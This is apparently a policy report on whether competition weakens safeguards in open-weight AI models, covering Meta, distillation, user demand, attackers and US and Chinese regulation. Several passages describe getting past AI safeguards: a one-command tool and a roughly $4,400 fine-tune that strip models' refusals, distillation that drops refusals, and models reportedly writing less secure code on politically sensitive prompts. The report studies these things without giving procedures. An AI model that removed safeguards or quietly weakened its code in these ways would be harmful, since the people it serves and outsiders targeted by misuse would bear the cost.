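Open models could still matter through the commitments that replaced the promise. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to matching its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all those who have such models, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety. A single competitor that couldn't make that case would release Anthropic from this second commitment. Some open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so their developers could plausibly count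 as competitors under both commitments.

### Meta keeps Muse Spark closed

Meta had been the best-known American supporter of open models, but it launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It offered outside developers only a private preview, which Fortune (2026) described as more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals.

Meta gave a safety reason for not releasing Muse Spark as an open model. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", as Chavez (2026) reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists refusals, systems that detect persistent misuse, and long-term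 monitoring of suspicious users as safeguards, but Meta could not monitor people who ran a downloaded copy.

Meta could have made a marginal-risk argument for publishing the weights. It tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on difficult steps in preparing a chemical or biological attack, with these scores:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
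| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta's Muse Spark was ahead on chemistry, but an open model did slightly better on biology and equally well on carrying out the operation. Meta could have justified releasing Muse Spark's weights by saying that an open model already posed the biological risk. It kept them closed anyway, which counts against the idea that developers simply match their least careful rival.

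Meta's motives were probably mixed, however. A closed model is easier to charge for, and *Life After Llama* interprets the decision as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. If Meta already wanted to close its models for that reason, it gave up nothing by citing safety.

Meta then published Muse Spark Open in October. The delay made the open release safer if Meta used it to remove the model's dangerous chemistry and biology skills. If Meta mainly waited for other open models to catch up, it was relying on the marginal-risk argument after all. Meta's policy requires a safety report for every open frontier release, which should help show which explanation is right.

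Meta's standards have clearly risen in at least one respect since its open releases of 2025, which had no public assessment. Its policy now covers both open and closed models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and the Muse Spark report is more than 150 pages long. Chinese open models became much stronger over the same period, so foreign competition evidently doesn't prevent a developer from doing more.

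### Can safeguards spread between competitors?

Anthropic hoped its original policy would start a race to the top, and says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and some companies began using filters against requests about biological weapons, as Anthropic had done. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the company's first policy to May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Governments in California, New York and the EU later began to require such policies. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for these changes, but the order of events fits its account.

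Publishing a safety policy is less common among developers of open models. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, promised to publish one when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul. None of the three had done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. France's Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and an institute in the United Arab Emirates had also signed but not published a policy.

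Some developers give safety tools away. Mistral says its open filter, Shieldstral, performs as well as filters seven times its size, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Alibaba have also published open filters, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard. Publishing a filter does little to weaken its developer's competitive position, because it makes a rival's customers safer without making the developer's own product worse.

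Any developer can also copy the idea of filtering dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI reused an existing filter for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The two were about equally good at biology, so halving the data apparently wasn't enough. Removing biology altogether might work better, but it would leave the developer with a less useful model to sell.

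### Distillation copies skills more easily than safeguards

In distillation, a developer sends many questions and tasks to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. The teacher is usually the stronger model. Its developer may have spent heavily on discovering how to make a model reason well or write good code, and copying the results costs much less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models, though the technique is common and not illegal.

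On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

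The second view seems more plausible. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and argues that distillation mainly helps with the expensive last step from a good model to a nearly frontier one. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants American developers to be able to use distillation legally too.

A student model learns only from the teacher's answers that its developer keeps. If the developer saves good solutions to coding problems and throws away the refusals, the student will get better at coding without learning to refuse. It also won't acquire the teacher's system-level safeguards, which run on the provider's servers. The teacher's refusals do limit what the student can learn directly, because if the teacher won't explain how to make a pathogen, there is no explanation to copy. Refusals protect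 less against hacking, which depends heavily on general coding skill.

Distillation doesn't force a developer to be careless. No public test seems to have measured how much of a teacher model's caution the student model picks up, but a developer that wanted the teacher's refusals could probably copy many of them, or add its own safeguards afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, trained Inkling using data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and still tested Inkling for worst cases before publishing it.

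Competition among open models helps capabilities cross borders faster than safeguards. This can make open models more dangerous without any developer lowering a standard, so it isn't a race to the bottom as defined here. But it makes American safeguards less useful by shortening the time before an unfiltered model can do what American models can. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used to object to open models mainly because of intellectual-property theft and now objects mainly on safety grounds. Anthropic competes with these models, so it would have a commercial reason to make either argument.

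### Other reasons for weak safeguards

Testing a model properly is expensive. Repeating OpenAI's study would require a similar computing budget and people who understand both biology and AI training. A company like Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked computing power, would have to divert chips from paying customers. Developers would face this problem even without foreign rivals, but competition from those rivals makes it harder to keep customers waiting.

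Small safety teams are another plausible explanation, but developers publish little about how large their teams are. Thinking Machines Lab is also a startup, and its testing of Inkling suggests that small companies can test thoroughly, although it is harder for them.

Competition within China may matter as much as competition from abroad. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69 per cent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 per cent in January 2024, according to figures cited by Sequoia. A smaller Chinese developer that wants people to build on its models has to win them away from Alibaba, so it would be in a hurry to publish even if every American model were closed.

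Competition does not always push developers to release open models. Chavez notes that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach, despite the success of its open Qwen models. A company whose open models are popular enough may prefer to start charging for the best ones, which would also let it keep control of their safeguards.

The companies that release open models face many of the same foreign rivals, yet OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab published detailed accounts of their tests while Z.ai published very little about GLM-5.2. Competition from those rivals therefore doesn't explain this difference well. It could still have made all the companies somewhat less careful, but neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is known to have tested more strictly in the past.

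## Do the users of open models reward weak safeguards?

If users preferred models that refuse less, developers would have a commercial reason to weaken refusals. Indifference can also weaken safeguards, because a developer can then save money by skipping careful testing without losing customers. The evidence that ordinary companies are indifferent to safeguards is much stronger than the evidence that they prefer weak ones.

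### How widely people use Chinese open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of open and closed models, give a better idea of actual use. OpenRouter counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, 111 trillion of them through six Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

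Researchers have moved the same way. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models appear in research papers about language models. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a report on 20 November on American companies that build on Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's figures.

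| What the source measured | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of prominent open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads from the leading site for open models | Year to November 2026 | 41% | House chairs, via Bot Mutiny |
| New models that people built on open ones | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
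| All tokens on OpenRouter | 16 to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | Yicai Global |
| Open models in papers that used a single model family | Published 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

The download figures are rough because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test can add thousands of downloads, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of customers adds one. OpenRouter probably attracts developers who like to compare prices, and its figures leave out companies that run models on their own hardware. But the measures all show Chinese models leading among open models.

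### What companies say they want

The House chairs concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. They had spent seven months investigating, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want American companies to stop using these models, so evidence that companies liked the weak refusals would have helped their case. But companies might not admit to such a preference, and three companies can't represent the whole market.

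Companies that use open models for work such as customer support probably have little reason to want fewer refusals. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Guests who want refunds are unlikely to ask for anything that a model would refuse. In April, a letter from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees quoted Airbnb's explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap".

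Other companies give similar reasons. A DoorDash co-founder said the company gave simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型* (华侨网, 2026). Lindy, a San Francisco startup, said it saved millions of dollars by switching from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that a cheaper model can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*).

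Open models also let a company decide where its data goes. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on the servers of US providers, so it doesn't have to send its guests' messages to Alibaba. According to the House chairs, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so their choice made the developers' models more popular but brought in no direct revenue. Some new licences, however, require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

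Usage on OpenRouter also suggests that price matters. In the November week, the four most-used models were all "Flash" models, a name that developers usually give to faster, cheaper versions. But when customers spend more, they often choose a closed American model. Software implementation was the largest category of spending on the platform, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of it, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website. Kimi K3.1 Pro came next with about 10 per cent. Customers paid a premium for Anthropic's models even though they have refused far more requests in safety tests than Chinese open models.

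An open model can also be popular after unusually careful safety testing, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was. Lambert and Brand compared each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as that model. Researchers used gpt-oss much less than Qwen, though. Among papers that used a single model family, 0.7 per cent used gpt-oss and 22 per cent used Qwen. But gpt-oss came out much later and in fewer sizes, so its refusals may not be the reason for the gap.

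All this is evidence against a general preference for weak safeguards, but it is also consistent with buyers ignoring safeguards altogether. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### Did bad test results drive users away?

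DeepSeek offers a rough check because CAISI published a damning report on its models in September 2025. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent in January 2026.

However, DeepSeek seems to have lost much of that ground to other Chinese companies. Xiaomi released a new model in December, and by January the company had 27.2 per cent of open-model tokens. If CAISI's report had frightened users, more of them would presumably have moved to American open models. DeepSeek has since recovered, and it had the two most-used models on OpenRouter in November 2026.

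Nobody collected these figures to find out whether users respond to safety tests. A proper study would follow DeepSeek's customers in the weeks before and after the report and compare them with customers of a similar model that CAISI hadn't tested. Without that comparison, a new competitor or a price cut could hide the effect. It would also help to ask company buyers separately how much extra they would pay for a model that resists hijacking and for one that refuses to help hackers, because a general question about "safety" would mix the two.

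### People who want the refusals gone

Some users want fewer refusals. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026 they found 3,471 such models, plus 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers.

Making an uncensored model used to require some knowledge of how language models work internally. In late 2025, a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. The number of new uncensored models published each month then rose from about 89 to about 338.

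Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. They classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent of all applications, and many others were for security work or sexual role-play.

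These figures count published uncensored models, so they don't show how many people use each one. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the results and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. The totals also depend on how widely researchers search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, started from 17,104 candidates on Hugging Face.

Demand for uncensored models probably does little to reward developers with weak safeguards, because people can strip the refusals from almost any open model. In the first quarter of 2024, only 1 per cent of new uncensored models were based on Chinese models. That share reached 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Garcia and colleagues attribute the rise to the wide availability of Qwen and found no sign that people specifically preferred Chinese models.

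Chinese models made up 70 per cent of new models in February 2026, a larger share than they have among uncensored models. If people who dislike refusals sought out Chinese models, one would expect the reverse. But the two studies counted differently, and people have less reason to make an uncensored version of a model that rarely refuses, so the comparison doesn't show whether these users prefer Chinese models.

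Removing a model's refusals is also cheap for a serious user. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. A developer that left out refusals in order to please such users would save them little, and could put off companies that don't want their customer-service assistant to say something appalling.

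### What attackers choose

Attackers want a model that will do harmful work, but they also care about cost. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software that lets a model run an attack largely by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

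The resellers offer illicit access to models that run on a provider's servers, so open models are only one of the options for attackers. If all open models had strong safeguards, some attackers would presumably buy from resellers instead, but the provider might then notice and cut them off.

The NCSC does not think AI has given ordinary attackers new abilities. In the cases it has seen, the weaknesses were familiar, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. But attackers can now search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly, and pay less for each attempt. An AI agent may take minutes to find a server that an organisation forgot to protect and that attackers might previously have missed for years.

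In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected most threat groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models. The House chairs describe a recent example from South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The chairs cite press reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

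The banks and their customers didn't choose that model. Even if every South Korean bank had used only models that reliably refuse harmful requests, the attacker could still have used DeepSeek's. Buyers control only their own copies, so even a company that cares about strangers can protect few of them by choosing a safer model, unless enough other buyers do the same to change what developers release.

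### Which safeguards buyers would pay for

Buyers have much more reason to care when a failure hurts them. Suppose a company uses an agent to read its customers' email, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that an attacker will hijack it and cause a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A model that is half as easy to hijack halves that loss, so the company should be willing to pay up to $10,000 a year more for it.

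Now suppose the same model also refuses to help hackers break into hospitals. The company wasn't going to attack a hospital, so it gains nothing from this refusal. If the model sometimes mistakes the company's own security work for an attack and refuses to help, the company will see that as a defect.

| Safeguard | Who suffers when it fails | Should buyers push for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to hijacking | The company that runs the agent, and its customers | Yes |
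| Writing secure code | The company that uses the code, and its customers | Yes, if they can detect the flaws |
| Refusing to help with hacking or biological weapons | Mostly strangers | Hardly |
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | Mostly strangers | Hardly, and less if it also weakens useful skills |
| Testing retrained versions before release | Mostly strangers | Hardly |

The market should therefore improve resistance to hijacking first. Demand for it should grow as companies hand more work to agents. Agents sent 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens by November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). GLM-5.2 fits this prediction only partly, because it resisted hijacking well but also refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

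Customer demand doesn't explain Kimi K3.1 Pro as well. Moonshot deliberately removed some of the model's hacking ability, a safeguard that mainly protects strangers and that customers had little reason to request. Developers evidently have other motives for adding safeguards, such as protecting their reputation or avoiding trouble with governments.

Even safeguards that protect the buyer will improve only if buyers can tell good ones from bad. Bot Mutiny says the House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. No company wants such code, but it would be hard to notice in ordinary use. People who use products built on another company's model know even less. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer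 worked it out. Until then, programmers who used Cursor could not have taken the Moonshot model's safeguards into account.

If buyers started to care about safeguards, they could switch models quickly. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

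## Are governments loosening their rules to compete in open models?

The US federal government loosened its AI rules in 2025 and gave competition with China as a main reason. Several American states passed new safety laws anyway, and in 2026 both the US and Chinese governments moved to control their most capable models. Even where officials cited China, it is hard to show that Chinese open models changed their minds.

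### The case against strict rules

If the United States made it harder to publish open models, people could download Chinese ones instead. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) calls policies that hold back American open models the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. The article compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less innovation at home and Chinese dominance in other markets. The comparison is a stronger argument against import bans than against safety rules, because a testing requirement doesn't shelter domestic companies from competition as a tariff does.

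The argument is stronger if early popularity helps a model gain more users later. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes this pattern for Chinese models, with wide use leading to improvements that attract more users. A rule that delayed an American developer by six months could then leave it with fewer customers even after the delay ended.

American politicians and companies usually make this argument about AI in general, not open models specifically. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could weaken American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models.

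Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the goal, then asks whether deregulation serves it. He thinks the case rests on three assumptions:

1. Moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.
2. Rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small.
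3. A country is safer if it gets there first without safeguards. Abiri argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everybody, including the country's enemies.

If every government gives up safeguards to gain a lead that none can keep, all of them end up less safe. This is the same game as the earlier one between two jurisdictions, except that the payoff is security instead of jobs and fees.

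Abiri's first point applies especially well to open models, since a country can hardly keep a technical lead in something it gives away. But this also supports his opponents' argument about market share, because users lose little by switching between nearly equal models, so a small delay or extra cost matters more. Whether his second point holds depends on the rule. Having to publish a safety policy is a small burden for a developer, but a ban on publishing the weights would prevent the open release entirely.

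### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the launch of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley and prompted an industry campaign in defence of open models. More than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July.

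The signatories argue that open models spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" that could "drive innovation overseas". They also defend distillation as a common technique, but accept targeted action against unlawful copying.

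Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate ones. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

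Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its optimism about safety. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for instance, a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and DoorDash, another signatory, uses one made by Moonshot. Anthropic sells closed models, and the first two measures it proposes would slow Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would also bind Anthropic, so that proposal is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

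Neither side wants a ban, but they disagree about testing. The letter praises evaluation but does not ask for it to be required by law, and it favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm is reasonable when the maker can recall a product, but it is a poor way to regulate weights, which stay in circulation. Amodei acknowledges a different weakness in his own proposal, which is that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological attacks threaten China too.

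### What governments have done

The table lists the main moves since 2025, including some that failed.

| Date | Move | Direction | Did officials cite foreign competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals the Biden administration's order on AI safety | Looser | Yes |
| May 2025 | The US House passes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which does not become law | Looser, but failed | Yes |
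| July 2025 | The US AI Action Plan backs open models | Support for release | Yes |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | Looser, if it succeeds | Yes |
| January 2026 | California's law on frontier AI takes effect | Stricter | No, the aim was safety |
| June 2026 | The US restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models, then lifts the controls | Stricter, then reversed | No, the reason was hacking ability |
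| July 2026 | The EU postpones its duties for high-risk AI | Looser | Partly |
| July 2026 | Illinois passes a law on frontier AI | Stricter | No, the aim was safety |
| October 2026 | China proposes export controls on AI | Stricter | Partly, through the wish to protect core technology |
| January 2027 | New York's law on frontier AI takes effect | Stricter | No, the aim was safety |

The 2025 repeal removed a requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Trump called the old order's requirements "onerous" and said they would threaten American technological leadership, as Abiri recounts. Rivalry with China was part of the argument, but Chinese open models can't have caused the Republican Party's promise to repeal the order, which it made in its 2024 platform, before DeepSeek released R1.

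Supporters of the ban on state regulation also warned that the United States could lose the AI race to China without it. Although this argument is widely repeated in Washington and Republicans controlled Congress, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In December 2025, Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The AI Action Plan is the clearest case of a government competing in open models specifically. It said open models could become global standards and therefore had geostrategic value. It told the government to support them, for example by helping startups and researchers get computing power. But it let developers decide whether to publish their models, and it did not lower any safety standard for open models. It also told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

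Some US states have instead tightened their rules. According to The Paypers in November 2026, California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

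California's law is good evidence against a simple race between governments to loosen rules, because many of the largest developers are based there and the state would lose the most if they left. The laws may have survived partly because they are easy to follow. They mainly require developers to disclose their practices, and none of them bans the release of open weights. A rule that stopped a Californian company from publishing a model comparable to Kimi K3 would be a harder test of whether governments keep their rules under competition.

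The EU's postponement is weak evidence that governments are loosening their rules to compete in open models. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the high-risk duties, which concern the use of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The EU did not delay its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which also apply to foreign companies. The European Commission argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, although it presented the wider package as good for competitiveness. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

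### American controls on Anthropic's models

By mid-2026 the Trump administration was worried enough about hacking to restrict an American company. According to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Trump issued an order on 2 June asking developers to submit models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release, so that officials could find out how well the models exploited software flaws. Anthropic then released Fable, a reportedly safer version of its Mythos model, without the testing.

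The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates to 12 June. The controls barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable, including those who worked at Anthropic. The department cancelled them after about three weeks of talks with the company.

FDD argues that sudden reversals like this have driven American firms toward Chinese models, but it offers no figures. There is also no sign that foreign competition caused the reversal. The episode does show how differently American law treats open and closed models. The government could cut off access to Fable overnight because Anthropic controls the servers, but it had no similar power over a published model.

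*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. A rule with this exemption is strictest with the developers who keep the most control over their models, and it could give a company facing licensing delays a reason to publish its weights.

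The US government has not barred companies from dealing with Chinese developers of open models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that as of October it had put none of them on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response: technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

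### Why Beijing supports open models

The Chinese government promotes open release. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Three days later, an industry ministry official said people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). A policy document on AI in manufacturing, translated by Georgetown's research centre CSET, sets the goal of a globally leading open-source ecosystem.

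Cheung and Wang trace this support largely to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, developers around the world can improve the model on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Open weights also let the government, banks and the armed forces run models offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off.

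Beijing also wants influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries get access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. This would resemble the Brussels effect, in which the EU spreads its standards by controlling access to its market, except that China would spread its standards by giving models away.

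Chinese companies also have their own reasons to release open models. A product director at Z.ai said the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. He added that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter the American market. In this case, distrust between the two countries pushed a developer toward the form of release that is hardest to safeguard.

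Some evidence suggests that China has softened rules to help its developers. The rules it adopted for public AI services in July 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its unrealistic accuracy requirement. Abiri notes that the final rules still required security assessments, algorithm filings and adherence to "core socialist values". He cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

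### Talks about restricting the best models

Xi's speech also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026) therefore argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi did not commit China to open models whatever the risk. Webster points out that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the models' risks unacceptable.

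One reason may be a version of the marginal-risk argument. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the most advanced Chinese models changed little. He said that few people have enough computing power to run such models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models.

That could change as models improve. Webster thinks it is entirely possible that hacking threats to Chinese interests will eventually lead Beijing to restrict releases. The earlier game shows how this could happen without a treaty. Each jurisdiction loosened its rules because it gained 10 and suffered only 8 of the total harm of 40. If more dangerous models raised the total to 60, it would suffer 12, more than it gained, and would do better by being strict whatever its rival did.

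In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Worries about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure for limits, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. But Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautioned at the time that officials had not decided anything.

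Chinese scholars have meanwhile proposed treating models according to how sensitive they are. At a roundtable that a court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic open models would only have to file information with a regulator.
- Frontier open models would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security.

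Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. That would be stricter than anything in American law. Cheung and Wang stress that in August scholars and state media were still only discussing the tiered approach, though it was gaining support.

### What China's October draft would restrict

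On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters may not send technologies listed as prohibited abroad, and they need a licence for those listed as restricted (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025).

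The fullest account is Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The table combines it with details from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) and *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

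| What a company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Export a large model trained on China's "core data", or an agent that serves defence, core government work or key information infrastructure | Prohibited |
| Export a model trained on "important data", whatever its size | Restricted |
| Move large-model technology abroad if it passes a threshold, such as 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten in certain assessments | Controlled |
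| Install a controlled model on servers in another country | Can be restricted |
| Run such a model abroad on the company's own cloud | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Export open-source AI technology | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Offer foreigners access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Put a lightweight model on a phone or similar device | Outside the controls |
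| Share technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size threshold, but its weights were already public. It is less clear how the ministries would treat the next model of that size. An automatic licence normally goes to anyone who meets the stated conditions, so it would record releases more than it would check their safety. It would still give officials a chance to stop a release, which US officials lack.

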